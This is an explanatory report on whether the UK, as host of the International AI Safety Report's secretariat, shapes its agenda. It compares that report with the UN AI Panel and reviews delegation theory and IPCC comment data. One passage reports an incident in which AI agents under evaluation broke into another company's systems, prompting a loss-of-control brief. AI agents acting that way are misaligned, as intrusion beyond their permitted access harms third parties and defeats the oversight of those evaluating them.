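# Does a national host shape the agenda of an international AI safety science body?

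## What it means for a country to host an international scientific assessment

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from several countries review existing research on a question to inform policymakers. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Every assessment needs an office, a budget and a staff. The country or organisation that houses the staff is the *host*, and it usually employs and pays them too.

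Governments now rely on two international assessments of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the staff who work on the *International AI Safety Report* (the AI Safety Report) are in a British government institute, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) belongs to the United Nations. Other governments have to decide how much weight to give each, which depends partly on whether a national host affects which risks the experts study and how they describe them.

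### Why governments want a shared assessment

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) define assessments in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" that the public can read and decision makers can use. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The word "selected" matters more here, because nobody can assemble all knowledge, so somebody has to choose what to include.

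Most countries see an advantage in pooling expertise and data rather than relying only on their own scientists, and that advantage is large for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that nobody systematically collects and publishes information on what these systems can do or what effects they have. Private companies hold much of the crucial data and guard it, and expert opinion shifts as the technology changes. Pouget and colleagues add that a shared scientific understanding came before international progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it didn't guarantee that progress.

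Policymakers also have to decide when to act. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed. The latest edition of the AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". An assessment can't remove the dilemma, but it can show every government at the same time what researchers know and where the gaps are.

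Clark and colleagues report that international relations scholars expect national policymakers to discount scientific information from abroad, because policymakers suspect other governments of using it to gain an advantage. From their own project's case studies, Clark and colleagues concluded that an assessment needs more than good science. Its users must also find it relevant to their decisions and believe that the process was fair and took account of their concerns. Users could therefore see a scientifically excellent report as unfair if one country's officials were behind it.

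### The two AI bodies

The International AI Safety Report dates from November 2023, when the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present, including the United States and China, agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In the founding statement, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government announced that it had commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and would set up the *secretariat*, the staff who recruit authors, keep the schedule, collect comments, and edit and publish the report. Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advises on the drafts. The team published an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February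 2026. It also issues shorter updates between editions, the second in November 2025 (International AI Safety Report, 2025).

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General recommended a list of members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. At their first meeting, in March, the members elected Bengio, again, and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs. UN staff provide the secretariat. The Panel's mandate covers AI's opportunities, impacts and risks, but excludes military uses. Its Preliminary Report (United Nations, 2026), released on 1 July, covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and its first comprehensive report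 is due in 2027. In September the Panel added a short brief on loss of control, which means that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief was written in response to an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models.

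### Four things that "hosting" bundles together

When people say that the UK hosts the AI Safety Report, they run together several arrangements that could each belong to someone different.

One meaning of hosting is housing the staff, and Britain shares even that role. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists nine secretariat members at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and five at Mila, the Montréal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Location matters because people absorb the concerns of the colleagues around them, whoever employs them.

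Funding an assessment is separate from hosting it, so an assessment with a neutral host can still depend on its funders. In the IPCC, a single government usually pays for each working group's support team, though the panel as a whole belongs to 195 governments. Pouget and colleagues considered the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, as a future home for an AI assessment. They noted that the council often receives funding project by project, so its independence would depend partly on its funders.

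Employment can also tie an assessment's staff to a government. A government can second an official to an assessment, lending the person while keeping them on its payroll, and that official will normally expect to return to a career there. The UN Panel's secretariat draws its staff from several parts of the UN system, including its telecommunications agency and UNESCO, so they do not all share one employer's outlook.

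The host's last power is choosing the chair, and for the AI Safety Report this may be the most consequential one. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final decision on scope, writers and wording. The UK chose the chair "as host of the AI Safety Summit", so holding a two-day meeting led to the much longer job of hosting a scientific body. In the UN Panel, the members chose their own chairs, and the organisation that supplies the staff had no vote.

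### What a host could change

The most obvious thing a host might shape is the *agenda*, meaning the topics an assessment covers, the space each gets and their order of priority. Much of the agenda is set during *scoping*, when someone decides a report's outline and limits before drafting begins. A limit that looks technical can alter the conclusions. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, director of the European Environment Agency, gives an example in the preface to Eckley's 2001 workshop report, *Designing effective assessments*. He cites an assessment of efforts to reduce acid pollution in Europe. Burning less fossil fuel to cut that pollution also helps the climate, and when analysts left this benefit out of scope, the costs of the clean-up came out much higher.

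The AI Safety Report's scope was shaped by the UK as host, its chair and the countries at Bletchley. The chair has the final say, but the UK had already described the project as having a "narrowly defined scope" three months before it published the procedures that gave him that authority. The countries at Bletchley had also agreed to support a report specifically on frontier AI.

*Framing* is the way an assessment describes a topic, for example as a matter of safety, security, fairness or economic opportunity. Eckley gives the example of climate change, which one group of experts might present as a problem of energy policy and another as a problem of vulnerability to a less stable climate. The two groups could cite the same studies but lead ministers to consult different departments. The AI assessment's framing changed with its title, which began as a "State of the Science" report. Officials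 had renamed it a report on "Advanced AI Safety" by the time the UK government published *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. Readers expect a report on safety to discuss hazards. Pouget and colleagues record that Ireland's representative on the advisory panel objected to the 2024 interim report's general tone as "excessively negative". The objection is evidence that participating governments care about framing, but it does not show whether the tone was due to the British host, the chair, the mandate to study risks, or the state of the evidence.

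A host might also affect the choice of authors. The secretariat of the AI Safety Report handles recruitment and advises the chair on the writing group, though the chair decides. Staff can only suggest people they have heard of, and those people will tend to come from their employer's network.

A host's influence on timing is easier to see from outside than its other influence. The UK promised the first report before the next summit, and the interim edition appeared in time for the Seoul summit and the full report in time for the Paris one. Such deadlines limit how long reviewers have and how recent the evidence can be. Diplomatic deadlines are not unique to national hosts, however. The UN Panel released its Preliminary Report five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss it. An IPCC assessment cycle, by comparison, typically takes five to seven years.

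A host's largest possible effect is on whether the report appears at all. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the page on which it published the first full edition, the UK government committed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. If no country had volunteered, there might have been no report. A host could therefore matter enormously to the report's existence but have hardly any other effect on it.

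### The comparison that would settle the matter

A host shaped a report if the same experts, working under another host, would have written a different one. Clark and colleagues first defined the influence of an assessment in the same way, as its ability to lead governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted.

Comparing hosts while holding the experts fixed isolates how a host influences people once they are at work, through advice, editing, deadlines and informal conversation. It leaves out recruitment, which may be where a host has the most effect. A fuller comparison would give another host the same mandate and let it choose its own chair and authors. The two comparisons can give different answers. If the UK's main contribution was to choose Bengio, the same experts might have produced nearly the same text in Paris or Geneva, while a French or UN process that chose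 its own chair and authors might have produced a very different one.

The alternative to one host is always another host, and the UN is not a neutral one. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* how governments tried to insulate the Panel from the UN. UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donor money, and Oweke writes that some give governments self-serving advice. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues assessed three possible successors to the UK as host of the AI Safety Report on competence, independence, robustness to political disputes and global inclusiveness. They rated the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, strong on competence but mixed on the rest. They rated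 the International Science Council strong on independence and inclusiveness but uncertain on competence, and a network of national AI safety institutes weak on inclusiveness. These ratings are informed judgements about how each host would perform, not comparisons of reports they had actually produced.

Few international scientific assessments exist, and even fewer are hosted outright by a single government. Clark and colleagues list twelve recent global environmental assessments in their 2006 chapter, and none has a national government as its lead organisation. From their own cases, they tentatively conclude that the character of the responsible institution affects how much an assessment influences policy, though they call the evidence "tantalizing but anecdotal". Their conclusion does not address whether the institution affects what an assessment contains.

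A worse difficulty is that hosts volunteer. In November 2023 ministers told the UK Parliament that every country at Bletchley had welcomed "the UK's initiative" to deliver the report. The British government offered to host because it already cared about frontier AI risk. If a researcher found a close match between British priorities and the report's contents, the secretariat might have steered the authors. It might equally be that many governments wanted a report on these risks and the keenest volunteered to run it, in which case the next keenest would have produced much the same report. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because whatever led a country to host may also have shaped the report, so the host's priorities could match the contents even if hosting had no effect.

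The host's influence is also hard to separate from the chair's, because the chair arrived with the host. Bengio holds strong public views about the dangers of advanced AI. He told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI agents (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 23 September 2026). If the AI Safety Report gives much space to loss of control, that may reflect the UK's interests, Bengio's, or a fair reading of the research. Comparing the two bodies he has chaired doesn't isolate the host's effect, because the mandate, membership and secretariat changed along with the host, and Bengio shares the UN chair with Ressa. The Panel's September brief on loss of control could reflect a co-chair's concerns, or simply a response to a serious incident that had just occurred.

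### Influence without bad faith

A host can influence an assessment without anyone behaving improperly. The UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition, and Bengio and colleagues write that the 2026 writing team had full discretion over the text. Both statements may well be true in the sense intended, that no minister struck out a paragraph and no official ordered a conclusion. But they do not cover the mandate, the choice of chair, the shortlist of writers, the publication date, or the ordinary effect of working alongside people with a mission of their own. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) listed the interim report as "Product 3" in an account of its own output. This suggests that the institute felt close to the work, not that it acted improperly.

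A host's influence may improve a report. Pouget and colleagues call the British institute's expertise "a significant boon" and doubt that the UN could easily match it. If the institute's staff caught errors or pointed the writers to better evidence, the host changed the report in a way that benefited readers in every country. An investigator who looked only for passages that officials had censored would miss this influence and could wrongly conclude that the host had made no difference.

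## Why a host might shape the agenda, and why it might not

Political scientists developed most of their theories about who controls international bodies by studying lenders, trade courts and treaty offices. None of the theories concerns a scientific report run largely from one country's institute, so they need some adapting. They differ on where influence comes from, so each implies a different pattern that an investigator could look for.

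### Delegation and the levers that funders keep

In principal-agent theory, a *principal*, such as a government, delegates a task to an *agent*, such as a secretariat, that has time or skills the principal lacks. The principal cannot be sure beforehand how able or loyal the agent is, and cannot see everything it does afterwards. Principals usually respond with incentives and monitoring, as Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) explain in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. Agents keep some freedom, since close supervision would use up much of the effort that delegation saves.

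Many governments oversee a hosted assessment, but their power over it is very unequal. The British government can watch most of the AI Safety Report's staff at work, promote them, move them to other jobs or let their budget lapse. Other governments learn about the work mainly from drafts and from their nominees on the advisory panel.

Funding gives some governments a means of influence even over bodies that all countries share. The political scientist Frank Biermann noted in 2024 that 17 countries supply 95 per cent of the IPCC's income, and that the United States alone gave 39 per cent until 2017. Four countries supply 77 per cent of the income of the secretariat of IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. The donors do not make their money conditional on the findings, but Biermann wonders what would happen if an assessment ran strongly against their interests.

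A well-known gap in the theory is that whoever applies it has to specify what the agent wants. Economists usually apply it to people like lawyers, who would be in business without any particular client, so their separate interests are easy to identify. The interests of international organisations are harder to identify, because governments create them and write their missions. A national institute that hosts an assessment is more like the lawyer. The UK AI Security Institute would test AI systems even without the report, so an observer can infer its interests from the rest of its work. The theory therefore fits a hosted assessment better than most international secretariats, and it implies that the agenda will lean towards the interests of whoever pays the staff.

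### Staff with authority of their own

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argue that the staff of international bodies have power that no government gave them. This power comes from people deferring to officials who apply general rules and to officials who know more than they do. Both kinds of deference depend on the staff appearing neutral and technical. Barnett and Finnemore later developed the argument in a book, *Rules for the World*.

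Much of this power comes from sorting things into categories. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee strongly influences who gets protection. According to Barnett and Finnemore, its officials also came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, and so saw no need to consult them about whether they should go home. The staff of an AI assessment make smaller choices of the same kind. If they file job losses under "economic effects" and not under "risks", a report about risks may leave job losses out even though nobody argued against including them.

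On this view, the staff's professional training matters more than their government's wishes, though the host still influences the agenda through hiring. Economists would frame AI in economic terms wherever they worked, and people who test models for dangerous capabilities would still worry about those capabilities if they worked in Geneva.

Barnett and Finnemore write about organisations that belong to many governments, and their account relies heavily on neutrality. They describe UN officials spending considerable time and energy showing that they are not the instrument of any great power. Staff on one country's payroll cannot show that as easily. They may have as much influence as UN staff over the people drafting a report, who see their expertise at first hand, but less over foreign ministries, which know only who employs them.

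*Managers of Global Change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) collects case studies of international environmental bureaucracies. It distinguishes the civil servants who run an organisation from the governments that vote in its assemblies, and finds that even quite small offices could be influential, including the tiny secretariat of the ozone treaties. Staff at the secretariat of the UN desertification convention kept the concept of "desertification" prominent when it might otherwise have faded. But the climate convention's secretariat was in what one contributor called a "straitjacket", because governments were fighting over climate policy and would not let it develop its own agenda.

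Across the cases, leadership, expertise, office culture and the contentiousness of the problem explained more than formal design did. But according to later research that Biermann describes, the climate secretariat escaped its tight constraints after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, with the permission of governments that had lost collective leadership. Staff seem to gain freedom to act when governments are not fighting over a subject, or when nobody is leading. If that carries over to AI, the secretariat of the AI Safety Report had the most freedom at the start, before many governments had settled their positions on frontier AI.

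### Access without votes

The United States holds about 17 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), yet it can control the Fund when the stakes are high enough. *Controlling Institutions* (Stone, 2011) explains this by distinguishing the formal rules that govern ordinary business from the informal power that leading states use in exceptional cases. Other members tolerate the exceptions because they want the leading state to stay, and in return they get a larger formal say in ordinary times than their size would justify.

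*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) defines informal power as the ability to get a desired outcome, at some cost, by going outside normal channels. For example, a government might lobby the head of an organisation or influence its agenda. Powerful countries do this more easily because they have better information, "immediate access to key personnel", and more cooperation from officials when they make requests.

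Stone's theory is about powerful states rather than hosts, so it needs adapting. A host gets information and access more easily than a superpower does, because the key staff work in its own building. Hosting could therefore give a middling country some of the information and access that the United States gets through its power. The host would still lack what Stone calls structural power, which comes from having an attractive alternative to cooperating, whose use would hurt everyone else. Governments tolerate American exceptions at the IMF because they fear an American exit. They have less reason to tolerate British ones, unless the report would collapse without British staff and money.

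An organisation's rules affect how easy it is to influence informally. Stone expects informal influence to be easiest where an executive has wide discretion, and hardest where judges must justify decisions by legal reasoning. Legislatures fall in between, because they debate in the open but leave room for influence over the agenda. The chair of the AI Safety Report has executive discretion in the form of a final say over the report, so a host that wants to change the outline has to persuade one person. In the IPCC, an assembly of governments approves the outline of each report, so a host would have to persuade the assembly. However, a determined chair can also refuse a host's request, and no assembly can overrule the refusal.

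Formal independence does little to restrain a host that already has informal influence over a secretariat, and it may even suit well-connected governments. When governments designed the UN Environment Programme in 1972, before it settled in Nairobi, the United States and other powerful countries wanted an autonomous secretariat. Developing countries wanted governments to supervise it closely, because they expected to have less informal influence over its staff.

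The governments that created the UN Panel tried to deal with this by limiting what the staff do. According to Tony Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, they wanted the UN to give administrative and logistical support but not to advise on content or working procedures. It is doubtful that people can keep those jobs apart. The political scientist Hughes, in *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, observes that the IPCC's technical support units, each usually paid for by one government, have more day-to-day contact with an assessment than anyone else involved. Their staff learn which chapters are late, which authors are struggling and which arguments the chair is tired of, and this knowledge probably sometimes affects the text.

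### Answering to more than one master

The research discussed so far treats political influence as an intrusion. Work on *boundary organisations*, bodies that operate between science and government, assumes instead that both sides have to be involved. Guston and colleagues give three criteria for such an organisation. It helps people make things that scientists and officials can each use for their own purposes, such as a shared computer model. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. It is also separately accountable to each side.

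Guston claims that such bodies are stable because they answer to opposing sides, not because they are isolated from politics. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had Democrats and Republicans on its governing board and served committees run by both. Its staff had to write reports that either party could use, so neutrality was the sensible strategy until Congress abolished the office in 1995. Another example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution from vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, which distrusted each other's science, each paid about $3 million a year. The two sponsors approved appointments to the board, which then acted independently.

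A secretariat that answers to one government departs from this model in two ways. First, it is much more accountable to government than to scientists, because a ministry can end an official's posting, while the scientists can only complain or resign. Second, its staff have no daily need to satisfy another government that wants something different, whereas the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment had to satisfy both Democrats and Republicans.

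The AI Safety Report's academic chair and multinational advisory panel provide some accountability outside the host government. But panel members can comment on a draft without having any say over the careers of the people who handle their comments.

Balance also has drawbacks. When the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Health Effects Institute in 1993, it judged the research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness, and it advised the institute to relax its insistence on equal funding. Guston and colleagues also say that their workshop checked whether the idea was plausible and did not test whether boundary organisations work better than other kinds.

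Clark Miller, who contributed to the same workshop, thought Guston still separated science from politics too cleanly. Miller studied the body that advises the UN climate convention on scientific and technical matters, and proposed the term *hybrid management* for its work. To set rules for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions, for example, someone has to decide what is worth measuring, which is partly a question of values, and how to measure it, which is mostly technical. Hybrid management means combining these two kinds of judgement, separating them again when somebody challenges a hidden assumption, deciding which institution should settle which part, and making the result believable to audiences with different standards of proof.

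The outline of an AI assessment is a hybrid in Miller's sense. Even if estimating the likelihood of a harm is a technical question, someone must still make a non-technical judgment about how likely a harm must be to deserve a chapter. In the climate body, any country could hold up a decision, so even isolated sceptics had a chance to expose an assumption. Fewer people have that chance if a secretariat and a chair settle the outline between them.

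The audiences for an assessment also judge it on several qualities at once. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a study of water management, climate forecasting, farm research and fisheries, names three: relevance (*salience*), technical soundness (*credibility*) and a fair process (*legitimacy*). Clark and colleagues also found that users look for these three qualities in assessments. A serious failure on any one can undermine the other two. Many scientists worry mainly about credibility, but parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they were not asking.

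Efforts to improve one quality can damage another. Involving officials in scoping makes a report more relevant but can make the science look political. Excluding them protects credibility, but the report may then miss what they need to know. A national host's staff know what their own ministers need, so they can easily write a report that is highly salient in London but that a reader in Jakarta or Pretoria may see as reflecting somebody else's priorities.

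Two cases from Cash and colleagues suggest that foreign money alone is not the trouble. The US government's ocean and atmosphere agency helped fund two organisations that forecast the effects of El Niño. One served Hawaii, Guam and other US-affiliated Pacific islands. It met regularly with local water managers and farmers, used their data and depended on their continued cooperation. They came to see its forecasts as legitimate. The other was based at Columbia University in New York and worked in southern Africa, where it was "struggling as a foreign entity". The comparison is loose, because the islands had political ties to the United States and southern Africa did not. Still, it fits the idea that a host can earn acceptance abroad if users there have some leverage over it.

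### An invented example of who drafts the outline

None of this shows how much a host could move an agenda. One way to think about the size of the effect is to use a standard political science model in which one side makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a report's scope lies on a line from 0, which is so narrow that the report is useless, to 1, which covers everything anyone has suggested. The chair's ideal is 0.5 and the host's is 0.9. Each judges an outline only by its distance from their ideal. The host's staff draft the outline, and the chair can accept or reject it. If the chair rejects it, everyone gets a fallback that both sides know in advance.

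If the fallback is 0, meaning no useful report, it is 0.5 away from what the chair wants. The chair will therefore accept any outline no more than 0.5 away, which is the whole line from 0 to 1, so the host proposes 0.9 and gets exactly what it wants. If the fallback is 0.4, perhaps because another organisation is ready to publish a decent report, the chair would lose only 0.1 by refusing. It will then accept only outlines from 0.4 to 0.6, and the host does best by proposing 0.6.

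| Fallback | Outlines the chair accepts | Outline the host proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 |

The host's ideal and its access to the chair are the same in every row, and only the fallback changes. If the chair's ideal is *c*, the fallback is *q* and the host's ideal is a higher point *h*, the result is the smaller of *h* and *c* + |*c* − *q*|. A host that preferred a narrow report, at 0.1, would move the result just as far in the other direction.

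The least realistic assumption is that the chair cannot amend the outline. The chair of the AI Safety Report can, and if rewriting took no effort, he would set the scope at his ideal of 0.5. But rewriting takes time, and it takes knowledge that the staff may have and the chair may not. If the effort bothers the chair as much as a scope 0.05 away from his ideal, the host can get at most 0.55, even if the fallback is 0. A summit in six weeks would make rewriting harder and raise that limit.

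Britain's position was probably strongest at the beginning. In November 2023 there was no other international AI assessment of this kind and nobody else had volunteered to host one, so governments and experts may have had almost no alternative to the AI Safety Report. The UN Panel has since given them one, which should have weakened the position of any host of the report, whatever the host's intentions.

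Countries that join a body early may also set its agenda for those that join later. Hughes records that only 30 countries sent delegates to the IPCC's first session in 1988, and eight of them supplied 61 per cent of the government representatives. The following year, the panel set up a committee to broaden participation, but the founding countries had already established the working groups' mandates and work plans.

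### Why the advantage might disappear

These arguments show that a host has an opportunity to shape the agenda, but not that it tries to, or that it succeeds when it does.

An international body may have a host simply because somebody has to book the meetings and chase late chapters, and every participating government gains if one of them takes on the work. Political scientists call this kind of explanation functionalist. Stone points out that it tends to leave out the people involved. Traffic lights benefit everyone, for example, but someone still decides which traffic gets priority. Yet the functionalist explanation may be close to the truth for much of what a secretariat does, and a host that mostly provides a service need not change the agenda.

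The authors also have reasons to resist. Most have careers elsewhere, and their standing depends on colleagues in their field who will read the report. A host can offer them little that would make up for a damaged reputation. The host has a reputation to protect as well. Stone argues that a leading state cannot meddle too often or too openly, because meddling brings bad publicity and other members will leave if they no longer benefit enough from the organisation. A government that volunteered to host partly for the credit has little reason to risk that credit over something as minor as a chapter heading.

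Outside review works a little like a court. Stone thinks courts are hard to influence informally because judges have to give legal reasons. Similarly, an assessment's authors have to defend what they write with published evidence, and the secretariat's preference doesn't count as evidence. In the invented example, a reviewer abroad who notices a missing topic and suggests two pages on it has done some of the chair's rewriting. With enough reviewers like that, the effort of amending falls towards zero and the scope moves back to 0.5.

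This argument seems strong for the accuracy of individual claims but weaker for priorities. Reviewers can show that a sentence misstates a study, but they cannot show from the evidence alone that loss of control deserves 20 pages and job losses 10. Somebody has usually made that choice before they receive the draft. Professional norms have a similar limit, because they restrain a host only where the experts' priorities differ from its own, and those priorities may not differ if the host helped choose the experts.

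### What each argument predicts

These explanations can overlap, and more than one may be true. But they imply different patterns, and evidence could count against each of them.

- If money and employment matter most, the agenda should shift when a different government starts paying, even if the chair and authors stay. The shift should be largest where other governments monitor the work least.
- If the staff's expertise matters most, their professional backgrounds should predict a report's framing better than their country does. Two secretariats in the same country, one full of security specialists and the other of labour economists, should produce different outlines.
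- If contentiousness limits staff, the secretariat's mark should be clearest on subjects that few governments are fighting over, and should fade as a subject becomes disputed.
- If informal access matters most, the host's influence should appear early, in the outline and the choice of writers more than in the final wording. It should be confined to the few subjects that the host cares about intensely.
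- If a host's power depends on the lack of an alternative, it should shrink when a rival assessment appears and grow when deadlines are short. Britain's influence on the AI Safety Report should then have been greater in 2024 than in 2026.
- If acceptance depends on a fair process, governments that have no hold over the host should trust a hosted report less than they would trust the same text from a shared body, even if the host changed nothing.
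- If expert norms and review cancel the host's advantage, topics that the host favoured in the first outline should lose ground by publication wherever reviewers disagree with it. A change of host, with the same mandate and a similar mix of experts, should leave the agenda much as it was.

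## Statistical studies of nationality, funding and location

Too few international assessments have had a national host for anyone to compare them statistically. Researchers have instead studied things that happen hundreds or thousands of times inside one organisation, such as a government commenting on a draft, a bank setting the terms of a loan or a UN agency filling a post. With that many cases, they can detect small biases that the people involved may not notice. But each study covers only one part of hosting, and none concerns AI.

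### Government comments on a climate report

The closest study, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), examines whether IPCC authors are more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country they work in. It looks at comments on the Summary for Policymakers, the most politically important part of the IPCC's 2022 report on reducing greenhouse gas emissions. Governments send written comments on the draft summary before they meet to approve it line by line, and the authors decide what to do about each comment.

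The IPCC says its authors judge every comment solely on the scientific evidence, wherever the comment comes from. The Italian newspaper il manifesto reported this position when it covered a leak of government comments.

Governments sent 4,954 comments on the summary. Research assistants compared the draft with the revised version and recorded whether the text had changed to meet each comment, in letter or in spirit, and whether anything had been deleted. Crippa and Bayer then excluded comments from the European Union, comments that made several points or covered several passages, and corrections of grammar and punctuation. That left 3,646 comments, and the main analysis used nearly all of them.

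They also had to work out who had dealt with each comment. Every passage in the summary cites the chapters of the full report it is based on, so they could match each comment to the people who wrote those chapters. In one American comment, for example, the reviewer asked why solar panels and onshore wind had about the same capacity in 2020 when wind supplied twice as large a share of electricity. The passage was based on two chapters with 24 authors between them. Three of the 24 (12.5 per cent) were academics at American universities, and a fourth worked at an American national laboratory. The authors rewrote the last sentence of the figure's caption to say that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same capacity, and the comment counted as accepted.

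The authors accepted 31 per cent of all comments and deleted something in response to 8 per cent. The acceptance rate was higher for some governments with many authors, at 37 per cent for the United States and Germany and 43 per cent for Australia. But these countries also have well-staffed ministries, and some of them write in their first language, so they may just send better comments.

### Separating the tie from the country

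Crippa and Bayer dealt with this problem by using a regression with *fixed effects*. It treats the chance that authors accept a comment as a sum:

chance of acceptance = *b* × same-country share of authors + country effect + passage effect

The country effect is a number for each government that raises or lowers all its comments' chances of success equally. It accounts for lasting advantages such as wealth, language and the size of the ministry. The passage effect is a similar number for each part of the summary, since an unclear paragraph may attract good suggestions from everyone. The remaining number, *b*, measures whether a government does better than its own average on passages where an unusually large share of the authors work in its country.

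The table gives the estimates for three ways of counting authors, with standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Same-country authors counted | Change in chance of acceptance per percentage point | Change in chance of deletion per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| University academics | 0.007 (0.001) | 0.002 (0.001) |
| Academics and research institute staff | 0.005 (0.002) | 0.001 (0.001) |
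| Everyone else, including ministry officials | 0.005 (0.003) | 0.000 (0.002) |

On a passage about energy demand, British academics made up 12 per cent of the team, which gave British comments an advantage of about 0.09. When about a third of the team are academics from the commenting country, a comment's predicted chance of acceptance is 0.63, compared with 0.43 when none are. Both predictions are higher than the raw average of 0.31, so the gap of 0.20 between them matters more than either level.

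The effect is modest for a typical country. Suppose a government sends 400 comments and its academics make up a tenth of the team on every passage. The estimate implies that the authors would accept about 28 more of its comments than if it had no academics on the teams. They accepted more than 1,000 comments in all. On its own, the same-country share of academics explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in which comments were accepted.

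The evidence on deletions is weaker. The predicted probability of a deletion doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08, as the share of same-country academics rises from the lowest in the data to the highest. But the estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and it shrinks under logistic regression, a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes. It becomes clearer when Crippa and Bayer drop the 940 comments on which their research assistants disagreed.

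The result for acceptance is more robust. It holds when any one country or passage is excluded, and after controlling for a comment's length, readability and technicality. Governments were also no more likely to comment on passages that their own academics had written, so they do not seem to have targeted friendly authors.

### Favouritism or expertise?

A country effect controls for Britain's general strength in climate research, but not for special strength in one subject. If Britain is particularly good at research on energy demand, the IPCC will probably choose more British academics for that chapter. British officials can consult the same universities, so they will probably send better comments on it too. The chapter's authors could then accept more British comments on merit alone. Measures of length and readability cannot show whether a comment is correct.

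Crippa and Bayer tested comments correcting grammar and punctuation, where national ties should not matter, and found no effect. However, there were only 153 of these comments, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the main data. Even a precise estimate of zero would not show whether loyalty or expertise explains the main result, because neither should help a government get such corrections accepted.

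The tie does not seem to be strongest among the people closest to the text, which would have been evidence of favouritism. Having at least one same-country academic among the chapter authors raises the chance of acceptance by about 0.07, compared with about 0.04 when only the authors named on the summary are counted. The difference between these estimates could easily be due to chance.

Bayer and Crippa, in *Governments as Reviewers in International Cooperation*, studied more than 4,000 comments on the same summary. They found that its authors were more likely to make a change when governments wanted the same thing, and had more freedom when governments asked for opposite changes. An assessment's host would therefore be more likely to get a change that many governments wanted than one that only it wanted.

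An accepted comment may improve the text rather than bias it. Crippa and Bayer treat the experts' draft as the neutral starting point, and changes that favour an author's own country as departures from it. But the American comment about wind and solar made the text clearer for everyone. If same-country academics understand what their government is asking for, some of the extra changes may be improvements that other authors would have missed.

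### The survey and the experiment

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 IPCC authors from the two most recent rounds of reports to take a survey, and 225 did. About 60 per cent said they became authors partly to be more visible as experts. Around a quarter mentioned building a record for future appointments, and a similar share wanted to influence funding for climate research. Two-thirds thought that IPCC reports affect their country's research priorities.

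Crippa and Bayer used these answers and the pattern in the comments to develop an explanation based on careers. Governments appoint academics to commissions and nominate them for international jobs. They also decide which research fields get more money, often citing reports like the IPCC's. An academic who works on energy demand may therefore gain if the summary gives more space to energy demand, and a government that has made the subject a priority may gain too. The academic accepts the government's comment out of self-interest, so officials don't need to apply pressure.

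The survey included an experiment to test for favouritism directly. Respondents read six invented passages, each with an invented comment from a named government, and said whether they would change the text. Half the comments were attributed to the government of the country where the respondent worked, and half to a foreign government. The researchers assigned the countries at random, so comments from a respondent's own government could not be better on average, which avoids the problem of expertise.

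The study found no favouritism towards respondents' own governments. Across 966 decisions, the 167 authors who responded were about 0.05 less likely to accept a comment from their own government, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the comments that respondents thought unrealistic, the estimate was about −0.01. For the two passages on mitigation, the subject of the real comments, it was about −0.12, which could also be chance. Only the passages on climate physics gave a positive estimate, and the evidence for it was weak.

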